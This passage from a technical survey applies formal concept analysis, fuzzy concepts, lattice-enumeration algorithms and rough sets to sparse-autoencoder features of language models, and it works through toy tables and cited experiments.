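Intervals can also express absence. "Horse" and "sparrow" form a concept whose "dog" interval is [0, 0], meaning "animal but not dog". This is a drawback for a large dictionary, because a third token lies in the box around two others only if it is inactive on every feature that is inactive on both. With thousands of features this rarely happens, so almost every small group of tokens becomes its own concept.

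Fuzzy formal concept analysis keeps a single column per feature and lets membership come in degrees. The grade I(g, m), usually between 0 and 1, is the degree to which object g has attribute m. The method needs a graded "and", written ⊗, and a graded "if–then", written →, which satisfy

a ⊗ b ≤ c exactly when a ≤ b → c

A scale with these operations, on which every set of grades has a greatest lower and a least upper bound, is a complete residuated lattice. *Attribute Dependencies for Data with Grades* (2014) lists evenly spaced grades between 0 and 1 among the examples. A common choice for the implication, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is a → b = min(1, 1 − a + b). For a finite table, the derivation operators become

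A′(m) = the minimum over all objects g of A(g) → I(g, m)

B′(g) = the minimum over all attributes m of B(m) → I(g, m)

A fuzzy concept is also a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, but A and B are graded sets. *Formal Concepts and Residuation on Multilattices* (2020) extends the construction to scales on which two grades can have several minimal upper bounds.

The activations in the example can serve as grades. The extent of the fuzzy concept of "dog" then contains "poodle" to degree 1, "puppy" to 0.9 and "beagle" to 0.8. The concept's intent contains "dog" to degree 1 and "animal" to 0.4. The 0.4 comes entirely from "poodle", which has "dog" fully but "animal" only weakly. The feature "dog" is also contained in "animal" to degree 0.4. *Computing sets of graded attribute implications with witnessed non-redundancy* (2015) credits this graded notion of inclusion to Goguen and distinguishes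 it from full inclusion. Full inclusion here would require every token's "animal" grade to be at least its "dog" grade.

In the other direction, "animal" is contained in "dog" to degree 0.3, because of "horse". The Gödel implication, which equals 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise, gives 0.4 and 0 for the two directions instead. So the researcher has to choose an implication instead of a cut, and a single token can still determine the result. There are also far more sets to consider, since five tokens have 32 ordinary subsets but 161,051 graded ones with eleven grades from 0 to 1.

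### The shape of an activation region

Researchers mostly use a single cut at zero. A ReLU feature is then active where its score zᵢ(x) = ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is positive. These points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). Raising the cut from 0 to t moves the boundary by a distance of t/‖wᵢ‖ without turning it.

Several ReLU features are active together where their half-spaces overlap. This overlap is always convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every extent in the lattice of a ReLU dictionary is therefore the set of data points in some convex region. Two distant clusters can't form an extent on their own if other data lie between them.

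A Top-K feature's score also has to be among the k highest, so the region where it is active depends on the other features. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three features on a line and k = 2. Their scores at position x are 1, x + 2 and −x + 2. At x = 0 the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so feature 1 is inactive. At x = 2 they are 1, 4 and 0, and at x = −2 they are 1, 0 and 4, so feature 1 is active at both. Its region is not convex because it has a gap in the middle.

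Because of this competition, adding a feature to the dictionary can remove a cross from another feature's column. No token can have more than k crosses, so any combination of more than k features has an empty extent.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each kind of autoencoder suits a particular arrangement of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU features are each active on a half-space, so they suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A Top-K feature is active on a union of pyramid-like pieces, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. Switching to another kind of autoencoder can therefore make some concepts appear in the lattice and others disappear, even though the network is the same.

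### When features can separate a concept

Zhang and colleagues work out when ReLU features can pick out a human concept exactly. To do so, all the chosen features must be active on every point of the concept, and on each other data point at least one of them must be inactive. The theorems cover a finite number of concepts, each closed and bounded, and allow any ReLU features, whether or not training would find them.

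The conditions use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set, written Conv, is the smallest convex region that contains it, and a bar over a set means that its limit points are included.

A single feature is enough exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ $\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}$ = ∅

If the two hulls don't touch, there is a shortest line between them, and a flat boundary that crosses its midpoint at a right angle separates them. Conversely, if a flat boundary has all of C on one side and all of D on the other, the hulls are on opposite sides too, so they don't touch.

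Several features are enough exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ $\overline{D}$ = ∅

Now only the points of D matter, because different features can exclude different points. For each point outside the hull of C, a flat boundary separates that point and everything near it from the hull. Since the data are bounded, a finite number of these boundaries excludes all of D. The condition is also necessary, because any convex region that contains C contains its whole hull.

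For example, let C be the centre of a square and D its four corners. One feature isn't enough to separate them, because the hull of D is the whole square, which contains C. Two are enough if one is active to the left of a line just right of the centre and the other is active to the right of a line just left of it. If the corners are the concept and the centre is outside it, no number of ReLU features is enough, because the centre lies in the hull of the corners.

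The limit points matter only for continuous data. Suppose the data fill the interval from 0 to 2 and C runs from 0 to 1, including 1. A feature active at 1 is also active slightly beyond it, so no feature can separate C exactly from the rest of the data. In practice, we can make the error as small as we like. For a finite sample, we can omit the bars.

The theorems are about features that could exist. For the features in a trained dictionary, the test is whether the closure of C equals C.

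Zhang and colleagues tested trained dictionaries on eight separate clusters of points in a plane. For each cluster, they ranked the features by their individual F1 scores and intersected the best ones. For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU feature to 0.887 with seven. In a Top-K dictionary, it rose from 0.441 with one feature to 0.958 with three. One feature was enough for a perfect score on a cluster at the edge. These are the best results from ten training runs, and scores varied considerably between runs.

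Gains on real data were uneven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five ReLU features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. Across ten image classes and five star ratings, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with several features. But when Top-K dictionaries were included, 12 of the 15 did best with a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature is active only when it ranks among the K largest, so the other features already help set its boundary.

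The classes were often separable even when the learned features did not separate them well. On the photographs, a linear classifier fitted with the class labels reached an F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data, while the best combinations of features reached 0.897 for Top-K and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison is not quite fair, because the autoencoders trained without labels, but it suggests that the dictionaries lacked boundaries that the data allowed.

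Adding features also helps less in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove that m features can approximate a smooth, rounded convex region in r dimensions with an error of at most a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). In a plane, doubling the number of features cuts this bound to a quarter. In 768 dimensions, the size of their image embeddings, doubling lowers the bound by only about 0.2%.

### How many concepts a dictionary can label

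If every concept needs its own set of at most k_c features, a dictionary of d features can label at most

d + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k_c)

concepts, where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of d. With one feature per concept, a million concepts need a million features. With at most two, the limit is d + d(d − 1)/2 = d(d + 1)/2. For d = 1,413 this is 998,991, and for d = 1,414 it is 1,000,405, so 1,414 features are enough. With at most three, 182 are enough.

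This counts only possible labels. Many pairs of features are never active together, and different pairs may be active together on the same tokens. The result explains how a dictionary could represent more concepts than it has features, but the actual number depends on which combinations occur in the data.

### Strength and continuous structure

A more basic objection to the yes-or-no table is that some concepts are continuous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. Two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, used these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. Researchers call such curved arrangements manifolds.

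If each day of the week has its own feature and no two are active together, the lattice places all seven side by side. Monday then has the same relation to Tuesday as to Thursday, so the lattice loses the circular order of the days. If the features for neighbouring days overlapped, the lattice would keep some of that order, because Monday and Tuesday would share tokens that Monday and Thursday did not. A higher threshold can easily remove such overlaps.

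In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. The learned dictionaries split each concept's manifold across many partly redundant features, most of them active on only part of it, although a few features could in principle span the whole manifold. For years, some features responded to the final digit and others to the decade. A lattice can handle this particular case quite well, since a feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s would meet at 1987.

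The same study also provides a reply to the objection. Bhalla and colleagues reduced each feature to on or off, coded as s = +1 or −1, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features tend to be active together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, the couplings Jᵢⱼ grouped the features by manifold, as did the simpler rate at which one feature was active given another. The similarity of decoder directions and the correlation of activation strengths did not group them this way.

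On-off data can therefore show which features belong to the same manifold, even when activation strengths do not. But the test used only nine features, three for each concept, and recovered only the groups, not exact positions along a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because many features have mixed roles.

Another reply is that a circle of points need not mean that the model uses the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of three language models along the weekday circle and measured how the output changed. In an early layer, it changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Moving halfway towards the next day shifted Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of the time of day by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction associated with early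 or late times shifted them by one to two hours. In excerpts from web text, the activations also formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

For weekdays, seven yes-or-no columns may lose little about which day the model represents. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also found that when a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation usually stayed near one day's direction but lay 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt made the day certain. If the feature for that day stayed active, a yes-or-no table would record the two prompts identically and lose this difference in strength, which intervals or grades could preserve.

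## The size of the lattice and how it is cut down

Even after a researcher has chosen the rows, columns and threshold, the lattice can be too large to compute or read. The eight-token table has only eight formal concepts, but a table with 40 tokens and 40 features can have more than a trillion.

### Why lattices explode

The worst case is a square table in which each object lacks exactly one attribute, and a different one each time. Such a table is called a contranominal scale. Three tokens and three features of the eight-token table form a small one:

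| Token | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | × | × | |
| t6 | × | | × |
| t5 | | × | × |

The tokens with b are t2 and t6. Since t2 lacks d and t6 lacks c, they share no other feature, so {b} is an intent. The same argument works for any set of features. The tokens that have the whole set are those whose missing feature is outside it, and each feature outside the set is missing from one of these tokens. They therefore share no other feature, so every set is an intent. A table with n objects and n attributes of this kind has 2ⁿ concepts. For n = 3 this gives eight concepts, which is why the lattice of the eight-token table is a cube. The other five tokens and feature a add no concepts.

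Large lattices have no other cause. *Some Notes on Polyadic Concept Analysis* (2022) credits this result to Albano and Chornomaz, who showed that a large lattice always has a large contranominal scale somewhere in its table. Balchin and Spitz (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis and Homotopical Combinatorics*, give the bound. If a table with n objects contains no k-by-k contranominal scale, it has at most

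C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k − 1)

concepts. For a fixed k this grows only polynomially with n. But finding the largest contranominal scale in a table is itself an NP-hard problem, so the bound is not always easy to use.

Sergei Kuznetsov proved in 2001 that counting a table's formal concepts exactly is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class #P. Problems in this class ask how many solutions there are when any single solution is easy to check. A counting method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the table would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In practice, researchers usually count the concepts by listing them.

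### Close-by-One on the eight-token table

Trying every subset of the features would find all concepts, but it produces most of them many times over. Close-by-One, an algorithm that Kuznetsov published in 1993, finds each concept once. Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2020), in *LCM from FCA Point of View*, describe it as follows:

1. Put the features in a fixed order, and start with all tokens and the features they share.
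2. Add one feature that comes later in the order than the last one added, and keep only the tokens that have it.
3. Collect all the features that the remaining tokens share.
4. If this brings in a new feature that comes earlier in the order than the one just added, discard the result. Otherwise, output the concept and continue from it in the same way.

The check in the last step is the canonicity test. With the order a, b, c, d, the search goes like this:

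| Step | From intent | Add | Tokens left | New intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | all eight | a |
| 2 | a | b | t1, t2, t3, t4, t6 | a, b |
| 3 | a, b | c | t2, t3, t4 | a, b, c |
| 4 | a, b, c | d | none | a, b, c, d |
| 5 | a, b | d | t6 | a, b, d |
| 6 | a | c | t2, t3, t4, t5 | a, c |
| 7 | a, c | d | t5 | a, c, d |
| 8 | a | d | t5, t6, t7 | a, d |

The test never fails here, because b, c and d combine freely. If t5 were missing from the table, the test would fail at step 6. Adding c would leave t2, t3 and t4, which also share b. Since b comes before c and was not in the starting intent, the algorithm would discard the result, along with everything below it. It would already have found this concept at step 3. The test uses only the current intent, so the algorithm doesn't have to keep a list of the concepts it has found, and its memory use doesn't grow with their number.

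Ignatov gives the running time of the version that adds objects instead of attributes as O(|G|²|M||L|), where |L| is the number of concepts. The delay between consecutive concepts is at most O(|G|³|M|). For the version that adds attributes, |G| and |M| are swapped in both bounds. The running time is thus proportional to the number of concepts times a factor that depends on the size of the table.

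### What newer algorithms improve

According to *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis*, newer algorithms such as AddIntent, FCbO and In-Close have the same worst-case complexity as Close-by-One and the older Next Closure, but are often faster in practice. Most of the gain comes from spending less time on candidates that fail the canonicity test.

In-Close checks the earlier features first and completes the intent only if the candidate passes. FCbO also reuses failed checks, because if adding feature i to a set forces in an earlier feature j, then adding i to any larger set also forces in j. The algorithm can therefore skip the computation for those larger sets. *A New Algorithm based on Extent Bit-array for Computing Formal Concepts* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that stores the table by columns instead of rows, which takes less time and memory than In-Close4, an earlier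 version of In-Close.

Data miners developed a similar algorithm to find closed itemsets, such as sets of products that customers buy together. Closed itemsets are the same as intents. Janostik and his co-authors analysed LCM, a leading program for this task, and concluded that it is essentially Close-by-One with additions for sparse data. Its most useful addition is to shrink the table as the search goes deeper. In the eight-token table, once the search has reached the tokens with b, only columns c and d still matter. Tokens t2, t3 and t4 have the same values in those columns, so LCM merges them into one row with a weight of three. LCM also finds the tokens for all possible next features in a single pass over the rows, which takes little time when most cells are empty.

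Graph theorists study the same problem under a third name. The table is also a graph, with tokens on one side, features on the other and a line for each cross. A formal concept with a nonempty extent and intent is a maximal biclique in this graph. This is a group of tokens and a group of features in which every token is joined to every feature, and no token or feature can be added without breaking that rule. Pan, He and colleagues list billions of maximal bicliques on ordinary processors in *Enumeration of Billions of Maximal Bicliques in Bipartite Graphs without Using GPUs*. *Accelerating Maximal Biclique Enumeration on GPUs* (2024) runs the search on graphics cards.

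Balchin and Spitz obtained one of the largest exact counts by turning a problem about finite groups into a table with 109 rows and 109 columns, which has 37,799,146,070 concepts. The number of rows and columns is thus a poor guide to the size of the lattice. Their tables are small but mostly full of crosses, whereas tables of learned features are large but mostly empty. A parallel version of Close-by-One listed all the concepts in about 2.2 hours on a MacBook Air, or roughly 4.7 million per second. For a smaller group, their method took about 13 seconds, while an earlier one had needed a week of high-performance computing.

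### How many concepts sparse features have

If a dictionary has 65,000 features and 40 are active on each token, only 0.06% of the cells in the table have a cross. Janostik and his co-authors discuss an earlier comparison of data structures for these algorithms, which covered only tables with crosses in at least 5% of their cells.

Every intent except the one at the bottom of the lattice is a subset of some token's active features. A token with 40 active features has 2⁴⁰ subsets, about 1.1 trillion, so a million such tokens allow up to about 10¹⁸ concepts. This bound is too loose to be useful. All of a token's subsets are intents only if, for each of its 40 features, the table includes another token that has the other 39 but lacks that one. Ordinary text is unlikely to supply 40 such near-copies for each token.

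A random table gives a better idea of the scale. *On formal concepts of random formal contexts* derives the average number of concepts when each cell has a cross with probability q. For a fixed number of tokens n and features m, its formula becomes

E = Σ C(n, a) C(m, b) qᵃᵇ (1 − qᵃ)ᵐ⁻ᵇ (1 − qᵇ)ⁿ⁻ᵃ

where the sum runs over all sizes a of the extent and b of the intent. The factor qᵃᵇ is the probability that all the cells in the block have crosses. The last two factors are the probabilities that the block can't be enlarged by another feature or another token.

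With 65,000 equally frequent features and q = 40/65,000, a million tokens give about 120 million concepts on average, and ten million tokens give about 2 billion. Both counts are far below 10¹⁸, and nearly all of the concepts are pairs of features that a few tokens happen to share. The number for real features would be different and has to be counted on real data. It could be much larger, because groups of features that often fire together can produce long shared lists with many closed sub-lists.

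Ordering single features is a much smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues placed 269,580 features from 36 dictionaries in one order, which involves about 73 billion ordered comparisons if every feature is checked against every other. Most of these are unnecessary in a sparse table, because one feature can't lie inside another unless they share a token. A program can instead go through the tokens and count how often each pair of features is active together. If each token has at most 40 active features, it has at most 780 pairs, so a million tokens require at most 780 million additions to the counts. Dividing a pair's count by the number of tokens where one of the features is active gives the share of that feature that lies inside the other, and relaxed inclusion can be tested from this share alone.

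### Keeping large or robust concepts

An iceberg lattice keeps only the concepts whose extents have at least a chosen number of objects, called the minimum support. Adding a feature can never enlarge an extent, so a search like Close-by-One can stop going deeper as soon as an extent falls below the minimum. In the eight-token table, a minimum of three tokens leaves five of the eight concepts:

| Intent | Tokens | Stability | Δ |
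|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 0.82 | 3 |
| a, b | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |
| a, c | 4 | 0.44 | 1 |
| a, d | 3 | 0.63 | 2 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 0.88 | 3 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a, c, d | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The table leaves out the empty concept at the bottom, and the last two columns are explained below. If two concepts remain after the cut, their join also remains, because it is at least as large as either of them. The cut may remove their meet, however. For example, the concepts of b and d no longer have a meet, because only t6 has both features.

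The main loss is rare concepts, and most learned features are rare. If 40 of the 65,000 features are active on each token, the shares of tokens on which each feature is active add up to 40, so at most 4,000 features can be active on 1% of tokens or more. A 1% minimum would therefore remove at least 61,000 features before any combinations are considered.

In the random table with a million tokens, two features share 0.38 tokens on average. Even a minimum support of ten tokens therefore cuts the expected number of pairs from more than 100 million to about 0.03, while keeping almost all single features. Real features differ widely in frequency, though. Two features that are each active on 10% of tokens will share about 10,000 tokens in a million by chance, so a support cut-off alone can't remove coincidences between common features.

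Stability measures how much a concept depends on particular objects. Kwuida and Ignatov describe it as robustness to deleting objects from the table. Suppose we keep each token in the extent A with probability one half. The stability of the concept (A, B) is the probability that the remaining tokens still share exactly the features in B:

σ(A, B) = |{S ⊆ A : S′ = B}| / 2^|A|

The concept of c has tokens t2 to t5. A sample of these tokens shares only c if it includes t5 and at least one of the other three. Otherwise, the sampled tokens also share b or d, or the sample is empty. Seven of the 16 subsets meet the condition, so the stability is 7/16, or about 0.44.

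Exact stability is hard to compute for large extents and is very close to 1 for most of them. Delta-stability, written Δ, avoids both problems. It is the difference in size between a concept's extent and the largest extent below it. Equivalently, each feature outside the intent is missing from some number of tokens in the extent, and Δ is the smallest of these numbers. The concept of c has Δ = 1 because t5 is the only token in its extent that lacks b.

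The two measures are linked because a sample fails exactly when it fits inside a smaller extent directly below the concept. If that extent has δ fewer tokens, the sample fits inside it with probability 2^−δ. Stability is therefore at most 1 − 2^−Δ, and at least 1 minus the sum of 2^−δ over all the concepts directly below. For c, the upper bound is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.375.

Delta-stability is also useful when activations are noisy, because it is the smallest number of extra crosses in one column that would make the concept disappear. If b had also been active on t5, every token with c would have had b, and the concept {a, c} would not exist. A concept with a low Δ may therefore exist only because a few activations are missing, which feature absorption can cause.

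But a filter on Δ can also remove useful concepts. In the example, a minimum of 2 would delete the concept of c, even though c best matches the human concept C, and keep b, which matches C less well.

### Keeping the nodes that introduce something

An attribute-object poset, or AOC-poset, keeps only the concepts that introduce an object or an attribute, which are those labeled with a token or feature name in the lattice diagram. A table with n tokens and m features therefore has at most n + m such concepts, and they are enough to recover the whole table.

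*Convergence issues in Relational Concept Analysis based on AOC-posets* (Dolques, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of seven medicinal plants and six attributes, such as having useful leaves or being herbaceous. The table's lattice has twelve concepts, nine of which introduce a plant or an attribute. The other three are the top, the bottom and the concept of herbaceous plants with useful leaves, which contains angelica, woodruff and celery. Each of these plants also has useful roots or stems, so it first appears lower in the lattice, and the concept's two attributes first appear higher up. The concept therefore introduces nothing, and the AOC-poset leaves it out.

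For learned features, the AOC-poset would drop most of the combinations that make a lattice more informative than an order of single features. It keeps only concepts that introduce a token or a feature. A token with 40 active features is introduced at a concept with all 40 in its intent, and a feature is introduced at the concept whose extent is all the tokens where it is active. Meaningful combinations of two or three features usually lie between these concepts. For a million tokens and 65,000 features, the AOC-poset would keep at most 1,065,000 concepts.

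Dropping these concepts can also keep a later analysis from terminating. Dolques and colleagues study relational concept analysis, in which the concepts of one table supply new attributes for another, and the process repeats until nothing changes. This process always terminates with full lattices but may not with AOC-posets. They propose a variant for AOC-posets that always terminates because it never removes an attribute it has created. This would matter to anyone linking the lattices of several network layers in this way.

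### Implications from a sample

Implications can summarize a lattice without listing its concepts, but an exact basis is often slow to compute. *LinCbO* (2020) presents a faster algorithm for the Duquenne–Guigues basis. On one large table, it was the fastest of the methods compared but still took about 4.4 hours.

A set of implications allows the sets of features that break none of the implications. For an exact basis, these are the intents of the table, but an approximate basis may wrongly allow or exclude some sets. In 2017, Daniel Borchmann, Tom Hanika and Sergei Obiedkov studied bases that only have to be probably approximately correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a basis must wrongly allow or exclude at most a share ε of all 2^|M| sets of features. An algorithm can test a proposed basis by drawing random sets of features, checking whether each one is an intent, and correcting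 the basis when it finds a mistake. The number of tests depends on ε, δ and how many corrections the algorithm has made, so the algorithm doesn't have to go through every concept.

In the eight-token table, eight of the 16 sets of features are intents. A basis with no implications would allow all 16, so its error is 50%. Adding the single implication ∅ → {a} reduces the error to zero.

This definition does not work for sparse features. A random subset of 65,000 features has about 32,500 members, far more than any token has. Almost no random set is an intent, so the obviously false rule that every token has every feature would pass the test, because it gives the wrong answer for at most about 10¹⁸ of the 2^65,000 sets. To get a useful basis, we would have to draw the test sets from the features of real tokens. The guarantee would then apply to combinations like those in the sample, but implications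 about rare combinations could still be wrong.

### A few concepts as factors

Boolean matrix factorization is a way to find a small number of concepts that together account for every cross in the table. It writes the table as a product of two smaller yes-or-no tables, one linking tokens to factors and the other linking factors to features. A token has a feature exactly when at least one factor links the two.

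Radim Belohlavek and Vilem Vychodil proved in *Discovery of optimal factors in binary data via a novel method of matrix decomposition* (2010) that there is always a smallest possible set of factors made up entirely of formal concepts. Each factor is a block of tokens and features with a cross in every cell. If a block isn't already a formal concept, we can enlarge it into one without covering any empty cells. Replacing every factor in this way never increases their number.

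Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a greedy method usually comes close. It repeatedly picks a concept that covers as many of the remaining crosses as possible, and it can build each concept one feature at a time without computing the lattice first. The eight-token table has 20 crosses. The greedy method first picks the concept of b, which covers ten of them, then the concepts of c and d, which cover five and four more, and finally the top concept, which covers the single cross of t8. The result has as many factors as the table has features, four of each, so the factorization gives no reduction. No smaller set exists, because b, c and d form a contranominal scale on t2, t5 and t6.

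Factors would be more useful where groups of features fire together on many of the same tokens, since one factor could replace a group of columns. However, keeping only the factors discards most concepts and the relations between them. Different sets of factors can also cover the same table equally well, so a factor's presence in the result does not show that it is special.

### What could handle 65,000 features

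An order of single features is practical to compute, even for tens of millions of tokens, because the work grows linearly with the number of tokens. An AOC-poset is also small enough to store, but it adds little to that order besides the tokens.

For combinations of features, an iceberg lattice from a closed-itemset miner looks like the best choice. LCM, one such miner, was designed for large, sparse tables. The minimum support can start high and be lowered until there are too many concepts to manage. Running the miner on a copy of the table with each column shuffled would show how many of the concepts at each support level are due to chance. Delta-stability could then filter the results, since it requires only one more pass over the tokens of each concept.

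A full lattice is much less promising. At the speed Balchin and Spitz reached, computing 2 billion concepts would take about seven minutes, but each of their extents had at most 109 members, and computing with millions of tokens is slower. If all 2⁴⁰ subsets of even one token's features were concepts, computing them would take 2.7 days at that speed. Nobody could read the result, which is a bigger problem than the computing time. An exact implication basis is no more realistic, since it can also grow exponentially. A greedy factorization would have to cover 40 million crosses for a million tokens. Computing the first few hundred factors seems feasible, but a complete factorization might need nearly as many factors as there are features.

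These are estimates from the size of the table, since Zhang and colleagues did not attempt a full lattice. They used 168,964 tokens, left out features that were active on fewer than 30 training tokens or on too many, and ordered the rest one by one. The only combinations they examined were 120 selected pairs. They report no total number of concepts for any of the 36 dictionaries, and no iceberg lattice, stability scores, sampled basis or factorization. Counting the concepts of one such dictionary at several support levels would be a natural first experiment.

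## Rough sets and the treatment of boundary cases

Rough sets avoid the explosion of concepts because they deal with one category at a time, such as the human concept C in the eight-token table. They group tokens that have identical features, so there are never more groups than tokens.

### Approximating C with three features

Two tokens are indiscernible with respect to a set of features if each of these features is active on both tokens or on neither. This divides the tokens into separate classes. If [x] stands for the class that contains token x, the approximations of C are

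lower(C) = {x : [x] ⊆ C}

upper(C) = {x : [x] ∩ C ≠ ∅}

The lower approximation contains the tokens that certainly belong to C. The upper approximation also includes the boundary region, the tokens whose features don't determine whether they belong to C.

Features a, b and c divide the eight tokens into four classes:

| Active features | Tokens | Members in C | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | t2, t3, t4 | all | lower approximation |
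| a, c | t5 | all | lower approximation |
| a, b | t1, t6 | only t1 | boundary |
| a | t7, t8 | none | outside |

C includes t1 but not t6, and none of the three features distinguishes these two tokens. The lower approximation of C is therefore t2 to t5, and the upper approximation is t1 to t6. The accuracy is the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one, here 4/6, or about 0.67.

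Feature d distinguishes t6 from t1 because it is active on t6 but not on t1. With all four features, C is the union of three classes, {t1}, {t2, t3, t4} and {t5}. Howlader and Banerjee (2022), in *A non-distributive logic for semiconcepts of a context and its modal extension*, call such a union a definable set. The boundary is now empty, and the accuracy is 1.

The exact closure of C is much less informative, since it contains all eight tokens with or without d. The upper approximation can never be larger than the closure, because the closure is a union of classes that contains C. It is often smaller because rough sets also use the absence of features and can join several classes with "or". The drawback is a longer description, since an approximation may need a separate pattern for every class, while a closure needs only one list of features. For C, the patterns shorten to "c, or b without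 d", but other categories may have no such short form.

The accuracy also depends on which side of the boundary we measure. With a, b and c, the tokens outside C have a lower approximation of two tokens and an upper approximation of four, so their accuracy is only 0.5, although the boundary is the same. *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets* (Guo and Li, 2023) uses a measure that treats both sides alike, the share of all objects outside the boundary. In the example, this share is 6/8, and adding d raises it to 1. The paper defines an attribute's importance as the gain from adding it, which is 2/8 for d.

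### Finding the features that matter

A reduct is a minimal set of attributes that produces the same classes as the full set. In the toy table, we can drop a because it is active everywhere. Dropping b as well would merge t1 with t8, dropping c would merge t5 with t7, and dropping d would merge t1 with t6. The only reduct is therefore {b, c, d}. Any two of these features give C an accuracy of 4/6, but they leave different tokens undecided:

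| Features | Boundary of C |
|---|---|
| b, c | t1, t6 |
| b, d | t5, t7 |
| c, d | t1, t8 |

Larger tables often have several reducts. *A Framework for Intelligent Medical Diagnosis Using Rough Set* (Tripathy, Acharjya and Cynthya, 2013) uses a table of ten patients and six symptoms. The table has three reducts, each of which is enough to distinguish all ten patients: cough, vomiting and temperature; shivering, nasal bleeding and temperature; and cough, vomiting and nasal bleeding. No symptom belongs to all three, so the core, the set of attributes found in every reduct, is empty. A feature's presence in one reduct is thus weak evidence that it is important. If two features in a dictionary are active on exactly the same tokens, a reduct may contain either but never both.

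We can easily find a reduct by going through the features and deleting each one whose removal leaves the classes unchanged. Finding the smallest reduct is much harder. For every pair of tokens in different classes, we can list the features on which they differ. A set of features preserves the classes if and only if it includes at least one feature from every list. In the toy table, t1 and t6 differ only in d, t1 and t2 only in c, and t1 and t8 only in b, so all three features are necessary.

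Choosing the fewest features that include a member of every list is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. We can also turn any hitting set problem into a table by making each list a row with crosses for its members and adding one empty row. A set of features separates the empty row from the others exactly when it includes a member of every list. Finding the fewest features that still define a given category is therefore NP-hard. Andrzej Skowron and Cecylia Rauszer proved in 1992 that finding a smallest reduct is also NP-hard.

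In practice, a greedy method can repeatedly add the feature that appears in the most remaining lists. But a million tokens form about 500 billion pairs, and for that many lists the standard guarantee only limits the result to about 28 times the smallest possible size.

### When every token is unique

The main danger of rough sets is that they can define any group of objects if each object has a unique pattern of attributes. Tripathy and colleagues illustrate approximation with a group of four patients out of ten, using cough, vomiting, shivering and delirium as attributes. Three of the four are in the lower approximation. The fourth has the same symptom pattern as a patient outside the group, so the upper approximation contains five patients and the accuracy is 3/5. Adding temperature as an attribute gives each patient a unique pattern. This raises the accuracy to 1, but it would also be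 1 for any other group, including one picked at random.

A table of learned features is likely to be in this state from the start. If features were independent and each was active on 1% of tokens, then with about 1,350 features, a million tokens would contain, on average, less than one pair with the same active features. Real features are not independent, but dictionaries contain many thousands of them. An indiscernibility class corresponds to a region where every feature in the dictionary has a specified on-off state. Zhang and colleagues note that such a region "can be too small", so they work with regions that require a few chosen features to be active and leave the rest open.

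Such classes also don't help with new text. A token whose pattern does not occur in the sample belongs to none of the existing classes, so the approximations can't be used to determine whether it belongs to C.

One way to keep classes from being too small is to use few attributes. *Bayesian Approach to Neuro-Rough Models for Modelling HIV* (Marwala and Crossingham, 2007) described 12,945 pregnant women by six demographic attributes, each divided into four ranges. Of the 4,096 possible patterns, only 452 occurred, so the average class had about 29 members.

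Ten features give at most 1,024 patterns, so the 168,964 tokens that Zhang and colleagues used would form classes averaging at least 165 members. A researcher could pick the ten features that best match C on one set of tokens and measure the accuracy on another. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would show how much accuracy arises by chance.

### Similar tokens instead of identical ones

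The exact set of features active on a word can change even when the word's meaning barely does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel." They added up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the features active on the noun itself. Typically, 20–60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. If features behaved like a list of properties, all of the original ones would have stayed active.

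Many of the lost features had dropped out by only a small margin. Bolik and colleagues found that, in a small Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost features that had been detectable in earlier layers had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. Feature absorption is probably not the main cause, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed similar losses. Whatever the cause, "shovel" and "yellow shovel" would almost always fall into different indiscernibility classes.

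A tolerance relation relates similar tokens even if they are not identical. Every token is related to itself, and the relation holds in both directions, but it need not be transitive. The approximations use the same formulas as before, with the set of tokens similar to x in place of [x].

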